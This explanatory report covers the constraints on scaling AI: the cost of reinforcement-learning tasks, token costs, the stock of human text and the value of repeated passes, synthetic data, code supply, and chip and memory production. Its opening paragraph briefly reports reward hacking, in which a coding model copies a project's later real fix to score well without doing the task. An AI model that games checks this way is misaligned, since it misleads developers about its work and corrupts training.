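Good tasks are harder to get. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build training environments, for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare software tasks at $20,000. The interviewees said quality control was harder than finding experts. Their biggest worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding model might copy the real fix from a project's later history, and training would then reinforce the cheating.

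A task also stops being useful for training once the model succeeds on every attempt, because all the scores are then equal and the model learns nothing from them. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested moving on at around 70%.

*Learning from Less* (2026) cites experiments on models with up to 14 billion parameters, in which reusing maths problems up to 25 times worked almost as well as using new ones. More attempts at each problem also help, but Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a limit in *IsoCompute Playbook*. They used about 120,000 hours on H200 chips to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. As compute grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off, and 2,048 attempts brought no improvement over 512. They attribute this to the fixed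 set of problems, since extra attempts can't replace new ones.

Spending suggests that compute is still the larger constraint. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* makes a similar comparison for a single task. If a training run attempts the task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, the compute costs $480. Using the task in five runs costs $2,400, which is more than the price of most tasks. Mechanize's business is making such tasks, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic shows why a company would pay more for a task that works. Varied, reliable tasks at the right difficulty are scarce, and companies can't quickly find enough people to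 check them just by spending more.

### Paying again on every request

Longer reasoning reduces the number of programmers that a data center can serve. If a model writes 30 times as many tokens per request, the same hardware, producing tokens at the same rate, can handle a thirtieth as many requests. The loss may be greater, because long contexts also take up memory.

More reinforcement learning can reverse some of this. Suppose Ord is right that ten times as much reinforcement learning lets a model reach the same score with a third of the tokens. The extra training uses nine times the compute of the original reinforcement learning and cuts the compute for serving by two-thirds. It therefore saves compute overall if serving would otherwise have used more than 13.5 times as much compute as the original reinforcement learning. That's plausible for a popular model, and the same chips could then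 complete three times as many tasks.

Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same result. On SWE-bench, a test made of real software bugs, Ord found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. Epoch AI reports a larger difference in maths. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December on a low reasoning setting.

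Using fewer tokens doesn't reduce the hardware needed in the same proportion, because the newer model may need more computation per token. GPT-5.2 used less than an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, including savings from cheaper chips, smaller models and shorter reasoning. It warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small models that account for some of that fall.

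Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. Meta penalised long reasoning when training Muse Spark. On AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally improved further with longer answers.

Programmers tend to use the savings on harder work, and agents' transcripts keep getting longer. Mechanize cites an Epoch AI finding that transcript length grows about fivefold a year, and extrapolates to around 500,000 tokens per training task. Processing that many tokens once with a model the size of Kimi K2.6 takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 32 seconds on an H100 at peak speed, compared with about a thirtieth of a second for a 500-token answer.

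## How much training text exists and what repeating it is worth

By the Chinchilla rule, ten times the pretraining compute calls for about 3.2 times as many tokens of text. People don't write new text fast enough to keep up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) compares growth of about 3% a year in web text with a fourfold yearly increase in pretraining compute. A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text again, generate more with a model, or look for text outside the public web.

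### The size of the stock

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) published the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* They put the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), most likely around 2028.

They built the estimate in four steps:

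1. Google's index, their stand-in for the searchable web, holds about 250 billion pages. This is the shakiest number, with a range from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, going by Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A token takes about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Simulating the uncertainty in every input gives a median of 510 trillion.
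3. Much of this is junk. Filtering experiments suggested that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough to train on once the duplicates are gone.
4. A model can learn from the same text several times, which makes the remainder worth three to five times its size.

With middle values of 20% and four passes, the result is 510 × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens. This is close to the headline figure of 300 trillion because the quality and repetition adjustments nearly cancel out. The headline figure already includes both adjustments, so multiplying it by four would count repetition twice. It represents only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text.

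Estimates like this change as researchers learn more about training. A 2022 version predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It assumed that about half of such text had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than those collections, which raised the estimate of available text about fivefold, and counting repeated passes over the same text raised it further.

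Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the 2024 forecast's range of 2026 to 2032, and adds that leading researchers have publicly said good human text has already run out. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their datasets. Meta's Llama 4 models trained on up to 40 trillion tokens, according to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026).

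Filters have since become much stricter, though. DCLM, a widely used open dataset, keeps about 6.7 trillion tokens, or 2.4%, of a raw pool of 280 trillion, according to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026). The raw pool includes duplicates, so the 2.4% isn't directly comparable with the 10% to 40% in step 3, but it still suggests that developers who want only the best web text have far less than 100 trillion tokens.

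Filtering doesn't have to be that strict. When Jha and colleagues trained small models, a single pass over the unfiltered pool worked better than 32 passes over the filtered part. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) compared filters that kept different shares of a web dataset. In short runs, the best 5% of documents gave the lowest loss. In longer runs a looser filter did better, and by 30 billion training tokens it had reached a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the best 1% alone. The usable stock of text therefore depends on how much compute a developer has, since developers with more compute should filter less strictly.

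*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* points to an opposing problem, that two web pages explaining the same thing in different words become closer to duplicates as models get stronger. A weak model learns something from each page, but a strong one gets nearly the same training update from both. Such near-duplicates also become more common as datasets grow. If this holds for frontier models, the same web contains less new material for each generation.

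AI also writes some new web pages. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by the company Graphite that found that, from January 2025, AI wrote just over half of newly published articles.

### When training runs reach it

Training compute is about six times the parameters times the tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, the number of parameters is the number of tokens, D, divided by 20. Compute, C, is then 6D²/20, which gives:

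D = √(C × 20/6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, would need 41 trillion tokens. A run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, training a model with 15 trillion parameters, would use all 300 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues put the limit at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP because they expect the stock to be closer to 400 trillion tokens by the time anyone uses it all.

Larger runs may be physically possible. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that a data-center campus drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 816 trillion tokens, or 2.7 times the stock.

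Many developers overtrain their models, which means training on more than 20 tokens per parameter, to make serving cheaper. At 100 tokens per parameter, the 20 in the formula becomes 100 and every run needs 2.2 times as much text.

Sparse models need even more training text, because only their active parameters count towards compute. A.X K1's budget of roughly 13 trillion tokens comes to 25 tokens per parameter, or about 390 per active parameter.

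| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 100 per parameter | Tokens in A.X K1's proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 91 trillion | 180 trillion |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 100 trillion | 224 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 300 trillion | 671 trillion | 1,325 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 816 trillion | 1,826 trillion | 3,606 trillion |

A training run with the same ratio of tokens to parameters as A.X K1 would use up 300 trillion tokens at about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only three times Grok 4's compute. At 100 tokens per parameter, using them up would take 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

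If the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a run at A.X K1's ratio of tokens to parameters would need the whole stock of text by early 2026. A run at 100 tokens per parameter would need it by around the end of 2026, and one at 20 by the start of 2028. If half of each run's compute goes to reinforcement learning, which doesn't use up web text, all three dates are about five months later. It is therefore plausible that some developers have already run out of good text, but this depends heavily on how they build their models.

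The need for text grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year at that pace. Doubling the stock therefore makes it last only about ten months longer, and tripling it about 16.

Progress could continue for a while after developers reached the limit, because they could keep the text fixed and spend additional compute on larger models. In a simple calculation with 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could be worth up to a hundred times more compute before the gains levelled off. However, serving programmers with these larger models would take more computing capacity. With the text fixed, using a hundred times the compute for training means a hundred times the parameters, instead of the ten times needed when the text grows too, and a hundred times the arithmetic for every token the model writes.

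### What another pass over the data is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), gave developers a rule of thumb that many still follow. As Sedova and colleagues summarise it, up to about four passes over the data are nearly as good as new text, further passes bring real gains until about 16, and the gains end at around 40. Muennighoff's formula for the value of the repeated text was:

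effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant fitted to the experiments. The first repeat counts almost in full, and each later one counts for less. The effective number of tokens never exceeds U × (1 + R*), however many times the text is repeated.

The total also can never fall, which is the formula's main weakness. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, a problem called overfitting, and then gets worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

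Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added an overfitting penalty to their scaling formula. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the unique text. To test the formula, they compared it with Chinchilla's and Muennighoff's, using each to calculate the best model size and number of passes for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Chinchilla's formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, Muennighoff's gave 950 million and seven, and theirs gave 2.2 billion and three. When they trained the three models, the losses were 3.02, 2.96 and 2.88 respectively, so the largest model, with the fewest passes, did best.

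*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) gives the most careful measurement of the value of repeated text. Chai and Xiong trained each model on some text several times, and trained others of the same size once on various amounts of new text. They then worked out how much new text would have given the same loss as the repeated text. For example, if two passes over 1 billion tokens match one pass over 1.9 billion, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a new one.

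A second pass turned out to be worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of new text, whatever the size of the model or the length of training. More passes were worth less, especially in short training runs. With five training tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeats had dropped to zero or below by eight passes. With 300, it was still about 0.65. The point at which repeats are worth half as much as new text, on average, follows a simple formula:

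passes at half value ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

With repeats counted as training tokens, the formula gives about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter, 8 at 100 and 10.6 at 300.

Making 5.5 passes over the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text means training on 550 trillion tokens. Of these, 450 trillion are repeats worth about 225 trillion new tokens, so the full run is worth about 325 trillion new tokens. That is close to the stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated from older evidence. But the developer pays for training on all 550 trillion, so about 40% of the arithmetic is wasted.

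The formula is based on very small models, with 23 million to 361 million parameters in the main experiment and at most 2 billion in any experiment. Chai and Xiong trained them without the usual protections against overfitting, so other training methods might allow more repeats.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are much more pessimistic about repeating text. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and concluded that repeats lose value as models grow. By their formula, the four-pass rule is right only for models of about 3 billion parameters at around 20 tokens per parameter, and larger models should make fewer passes. The 550-trillion-token run above would have 27.5 trillion parameters. For a model that size, the formula implies that repeating the original 100 trillion tokens any number of times would be worth only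 about as much as adding 10% more new text.

The two formulas therefore differ about threefold on how much the same text is worth, and both are being extrapolated to models tens of thousands of times larger than any in the experiments. Chai and Xiong's method is better because it uses measured losses. Qin and colleagues calculated the value of repeats from a fitted loss formula, in which a small error in loss can become a large error in value. When Chai and Xiong tried a fitted formula on their own data, the value of repeats showed no consistent trend with tokens per parameter. When they used measured losses, the value rose with tokens per parameter, whereas in Qin's formula it falls.

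They also explain why studies disagree about how model size affects the best number of passes. With the unique text fixed at 1 billion tokens, their 127-million-parameter model did best after about 15 passes and their 2-billion-parameter model after about four. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed at around four. Larger models do best with fewer passes only when they don't get more text, but developers will be in that position once they have used the whole stock.

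Sparse models seem to tolerate repetition less well. Jha and colleagues compared dense and sparse models with the same number of active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion. The dense models started to suffer at about eight passes and the sparse ones at about four. The sparse models were still better overall at up to 16 passes but had fallen behind by 32. The damage depended on total parameters. A likely reason is that the assignment of tokens to experts settles early in training, so each expert trains on the same small part of the text again and again.

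The evidence is mixed. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) found that reusing data to train sparse models of about 3 billion parameters reduced performance only slightly. Most frontier developers whose designs are public build sparse models, so this finding matters more than its prominence in the literature suggests.

Developers usually repeat scarce material, such as maths or text in a small language, more than the plentiful web text they mix it with. Sedova and colleagues at Apple trained more than 2,000 models this way, ranging from 101 million to 805 million parameters. The best number of repeats for the scarce material rose to between 15 and 20, because a constant supply of new web text kept the models from overfitting.

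Chai and Xiong found that going through the whole dataset and then starting again was far better than repeating each part many times before moving on to the next.

### Training recipes for scarce text

For years, developers had little reason to study how to get more out of the same text, because new text was easier to find. Kim and colleagues asked what developers should do if text were limited but compute were not. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, or seven for every token.

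With standard settings, the larger models overfitted. Stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if it keeps helping the model predict the text. Most developers set it to 0.1, following GPT-3, but the best setting for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With the best setting, the loss kept falling as the models grew. Kim and colleagues estimated that it would approach 3.43 for an infinitely large model, compared with 3.75 for the best version of the standard recipe. In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

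Kim's team got further gains by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns from the same text. Together, three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The team estimated that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The best ensemble they trained, with five 1.4-billion-parameter models, matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text.

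An ensemble of five models also takes five times as much computation to run as one of its members, and the gain would not justify that for anyone serving programmers. Kim and colleagues largely avoided this problem by having an ensemble of eight write new text, then training a single model on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its gain.

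*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that helps even when weight decay is already strong. For each piece of text, the model also trains on a copy with some of the tokens hidden at random. It must still predict each next token, so it can't rely as much on memorised details. This lowered the loss at every model size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on both code and web text, and the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The extra copy adds computation to every training step, but not to running the finished model.

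At the growth rates above, a 1.3-fold gain in text would delay the shortage by about four months, and a fivefold gain by about two years. The fivefold figure depends on a lot of extrapolation. Kim's team found similar gains at every size they tested, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the usable stock is about 60,000 times larger. Nobody has tried training models with seven parameters per token at that scale, and nobody could afford to, since 100 trillion tokens would require 700 trillion parameters.

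The methods are more immediately useful for specialised text. Kim and colleagues gave an existing 3-billion-parameter model extra training in maths. An ensemble of eight models trained with repeated passes over 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, while ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens reached 39.2%.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* goes much further, arguing that AI systems doing AI research could discover a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does, and that a shortage of data would then slow progress without stopping it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that sceptics doubt such a method would come from artificial data, or that money could remove the obstacles within months. The results on weight decay give Forethought's view some support, since a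 default setting that developers had used for years was far from the best one for scarce text. But a fivefold gain on small models is still much less than would be needed to learn as efficiently as a person.

### Text written by models

The simplest way to make new training text is to have a model rewrite existing pages. An article about volcanoes might become a list of questions and answers, a table or an encyclopedia entry. A model can also write textbooks or exercises from scratch.

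Compute isn't the main obstacle to generating training text. Writing 200 trillion tokens with a model the size of Kimi K2.6 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the training run that exhausts the stock of human text. Chips work far below their peak speed when they generate text, so the job would tie up more computing capacity than that figure implies, but probably still little compared with such a run. Companies seem to devote more compute to generating data than this suggests. Transformer mentions guesses of about 20% of their compute.

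Training on rewritten text can be much faster. Qin and colleagues cite one study in which rephrased web pages made pretraining about three times faster, and another in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made it five to ten times faster. These results measure how soon a model reaches a given loss, not how good it can eventually become. Stanford HAI describes similar speedups from training on a mix of real and artificial text, but says the resulting models didn't end up better than models trained on real text. It found no definitive evidence that artificial text can fully replace human text in pretraining.

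Qin and colleagues compared rewriting with plain repetition under the same conditions. A model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times, in styles such as a table or a set of frequently asked questions. Training on the rewritten text helped models with fewer than about 50 million parameters more than additional passes over the original did. Above about 190 million parameters, repetition helped more. The gains from both methods levelled off, and extrapolation suggested that rewriting would be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

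That last prediction may be too pessimistic, because the model doing the rewriting was small and a stronger one could add explanations or connect ideas from different pages. But a paraphrase contains the facts of the original and perhaps some mistakes, so it can't replace new reporting or research.

Training on model output can also make models worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. A model tends to slightly overuse common phrases and underuse rare ones. If the next model trains only on that output, it learns from a narrower sample, and after several rounds the text becomes uniform and unrealistic.

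Collapse is mostly a danger when artificial text replaces human text. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write training text for a new model of the same size. Because they mixed this text with the original 200 million tokens, the new model clearly outperformed the one that wrote it. The growing share of AI-written web pages is therefore less alarming than it sounds, as long as developers keep their older collections and can filter the new pages. But because of these pages, a larger web no longer implies a larger stock of human text.

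Artificial data works best where software can check it, as with code and formal proofs, because the check adds information that the model didn't have when it wrote the answer. Villalobos and colleagues said in 2024 that artificial data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as maths and coding. Stanford HAI reached a similar conclusion about pretraining in its review two years later.

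### Private, licensed and other data

A great deal of text isn't on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social networks and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding both to the web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because training runs grow so fast. Even that estimate is optimistic, because training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy, the writing is probably worse than on web pages, and competing companies own different parts of it.

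Paying people to write wouldn't close the gap either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Companies do buy smaller amounts of good text. Stanford HAI lists a May 2025 deal that lets Amazon train on the *New York Times*, as well as reported talks between Meta and other news organisations. A newspaper's archive is tiny next to 100 trillion tokens, so these deals are useful mainly for quality, recent facts and legal safety.

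AI companies also collect text from their users' conversations with models. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 45 trillion tokens a year. Most of the text in these conversations is model output, which has the weaknesses already described. The users' messages may be more valuable, for example when a programmer explains why a suggested fix doesn't work.

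Images and video could add to the supply of training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, which they judged too little to prevent a shortage. The Decoder, summarising a later Epoch AI study, reported that images, video and audio together could triple the available training data. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that finding data for the largest training runs of 2030 may be hard, but that artificial data and other media should make it possible. It is much less clear how much images and video would help a model with technical work such as repairing a database.

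### The supply of code

Good code is scarcer than good text in general. Lozhkov and colleagues built The Stack v2 from public repositories in 2024, and their training set had roughly 900 billion tokens, less than 1% of the usable human text on the web. AI companies may have more code, since an open project leaves some out for legal reasons.

Suppose a tenth of a training run's tokens are code. A run with 41 trillion tokens would then go through a collection of this size between four and five times, which is reasonable. A run with 300 trillion tokens would go through it 33 times.

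That much repetition seems to hurt models trained on code. When Chai and Xiong trained models only on code from GitHub, the loss was lowest after about three passes, compared with about four for web text. After 12 passes, the models trained on code were clearly worse than after one, while those trained on web text were still slightly better. Code is more predictable than prose, and in these experiments repetition did more harm when the source was more predictable.

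Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found almost the opposite pattern when they mixed one specialised source at a time with new web text. The sources with the lowest loss generally benefited from more repeats. Maths did best with about five repeats, and code, medical text and Wikipedia with fewer. The best number of repeats rose slightly as models grew, provided the training text grew with them. The studies differ on which sources tolerate repetition, but neither supports anything close to 33 passes for code.

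Mixing in other text may not help much when code is repeated. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, new web text reduced the damage from repeating scientific papers but did little for repeated code, perhaps because code has less in common with web pages. Sedova and colleagues' figure of 15 to 20 repeats was for other languages and subjects such as maths, so it may not apply to code.

Companies can get more code from their own private repositories, from those of willing customers, and from the histories of public projects, which show what each programmer changed and often why. They can also have models write new programs and keep the ones that pass their tests. However, much bad code passes tests, including programs that are slow, hard to read or insecure. A program can also pass its tests without anyone needing it, whereas most code in a working project was written because somebody needed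 it.

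## How fast the supply of AI chips can grow

Companies can manufacture more AI chips, unlike human-written text, but not quickly. A handful of suppliers make the essential parts, and a new factory takes years to build. The number of AI chips on sale in 2027 therefore depends largely on what those suppliers decided to build in 2024 and 2025.

### From wafer to rack

An AI chip consists of several pieces of silicon in one package. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory hold the model and feed it to them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but don't manufacture them. As Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, nearly all their designs go to one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A chip then goes through these steps:

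1. TSMC makes many logic dies at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. This happens about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.
2. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory dies on top of one another, and send the stacks to TSMC.
3. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. This is advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the two.
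4. Server makers build the chips into racks, and a data center installs them. CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months for this in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

Turning a wafer into working hardware takes roughly four to seven months. Adding capacity takes longer. Packaging equipment arrives at least seven to nine months after TSMC orders it, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. Building a new chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years and sometimes more, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS.

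### What held back production in 2025

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had used over 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and, by value, of high-bandwidth memory for their 2025 chips, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, had held back production.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because AI chip designers are almost the only buyers of these two parts and would have a high share even if supply were plentiful. Their share of memory also jumped in early 2025 partly because new American export rules had shut out Chinese buyers.

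Other evidence supports the conclusion, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and that large customers had offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. The low figure for logic means that phone and computer makers used most of the advanced logic, so AI companies could get more by outbidding them, without waiting for a new fab.

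Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, but memory became the tightest as TSMC added packaging lines. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Newer chips have more memory; Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

### The shortages of late 2026

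Logic chips have since become scarce too. TSMC makes both Nvidia's new Rubin chips and Google's TPUv7 with its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run at or above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips.

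AI chip makers can't meet demand for long by outbidding phone makers if they need twice as many advanced wafers each year. Unless total output grows, a 12% share would become 24%, then 48%, then 96% after three years. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report on the company's October earnings call.

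TSMC is now building much faster. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) describes a new 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan due to start volume production in the first half of 2027, and older lines that TSMC is converting to 3 nanometres. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that in October the company added another fab for 2028 and brought its second Arizona fab forward to the third quarter of 2027. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect it to invest $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027.

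In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, pointed to 2027 as the year when the supply of AI chips could meet demand, but in October the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Wei said on the October call that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

Memory will probably stay in short supply for longer. Samsung expects significant shortages through at least 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027*, 2026). The three major memory makers have reportedly already sold all their 2027 output (*DRAM Shortage Looms as Major Memory Makers Reportedly Sell Out 2027 Capacity*). SK Hynix's chief executive thinks the shortage could last until the end of 2030 (Reuters, *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*, 2026).

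Memory makers profit from high prices, so their warnings aren't neutral, but SK Hynix is investing as if it believes them:

- It wants the first cleanroom at Yongin, its huge new site in South Korea, ready by February 2027, according to Han (2026), in *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*.
- In August 2026 it committed $38.1 billion to new fabs at Yongin and Cheongju, according to Lilly (2026), in *SK Hynix Bets $38B On New Fabs*.
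- It plans to spend about $710 billion at three Korean sites over the coming decades and has brought the Yongin schedule forward by 12 years. It warned that even this wouldn't meet the projected demand, according to Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*.
- Its plant in Indiana should start volume production in the third quarter of 2029.

The memory makers were slow to expand because earlier booms had ruined many of their competitors. CNAS counts more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and three main ones now. Typically, high prices led everyone to build, and the new fabs opened after demand had fallen. The survivors cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money on memory, so there are too few fabs to meet demand today. High-bandwidth memory also takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more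 of it leaves much less memory for phones and laptops.

Packaging capacity has grown fastest. The figures up to 2025 are from Epoch AI, and the later ones are from equipment suppliers, as reported in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

| End of year | TSMC packaging capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | over 130,000 (expected) |
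| 2027 | 200,000–260,000 (expected) |

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging was still in short supply in September 2026, as was 3- and 2-nanometre logic.

Packaging capacity has lately grown about 1.9-fold a year while the total computing power of the chips sold has grown 2.5-fold, so computing power per packaging wafer has risen about 1.3-fold a year. If that continues, the planned packaging capacity would let the total computing power of new chips grow roughly 2.1- to 2.7-fold in 2027.

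The supply of memory looks tighter. Estimates in Digital Citizen's *SK hynix Warns 2027 Could Bring the Memory Industry's Worst Supply Shortage* imply that Samsung and SK Hynix together will make about 47% more high-bandwidth memory in 2027 than in 2026. To sell 2.5 times as much computing power with that much memory, chipmakers would need about 1.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. The estimates leave out Micron and may be poor, but they are a reason to expect either slower growth in computing power in 2027 or chips with less memory relative to their speed. Less memory would reduce performance most when a chip serves many users at once.

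### Stock and sales

The total computing power of all AI chips sold so far has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months.

The stock of AI chips has grown faster than sales are growing now because an early surge in sales multiplied a very small base. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so buyers added roughly 13 million that year. Sales 2.5 times larger would add 33 million in 2026, bringing the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 total. The same sales growth in 2027 would bring it to about 137 million, 2.6 times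 the 2026 total.

Sales may already be slowing further. Epoch AI found some sign of this in October 2026, but it wasn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which hadn't yet appeared in the company's reported sales. But Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and the average chip was more powerful.

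Growth in H100-equivalents also understates how fast capacity for coding agents is growing, because the unit does not account for memory or the links between chips. Epoch AI used a measure that includes both and found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Who holds the capacity

Five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

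The owners aren't always the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for cloud customers or for choosing what people see on Instagram and similar services. Epoch AI gives these estimates of the compute that five leading developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
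| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

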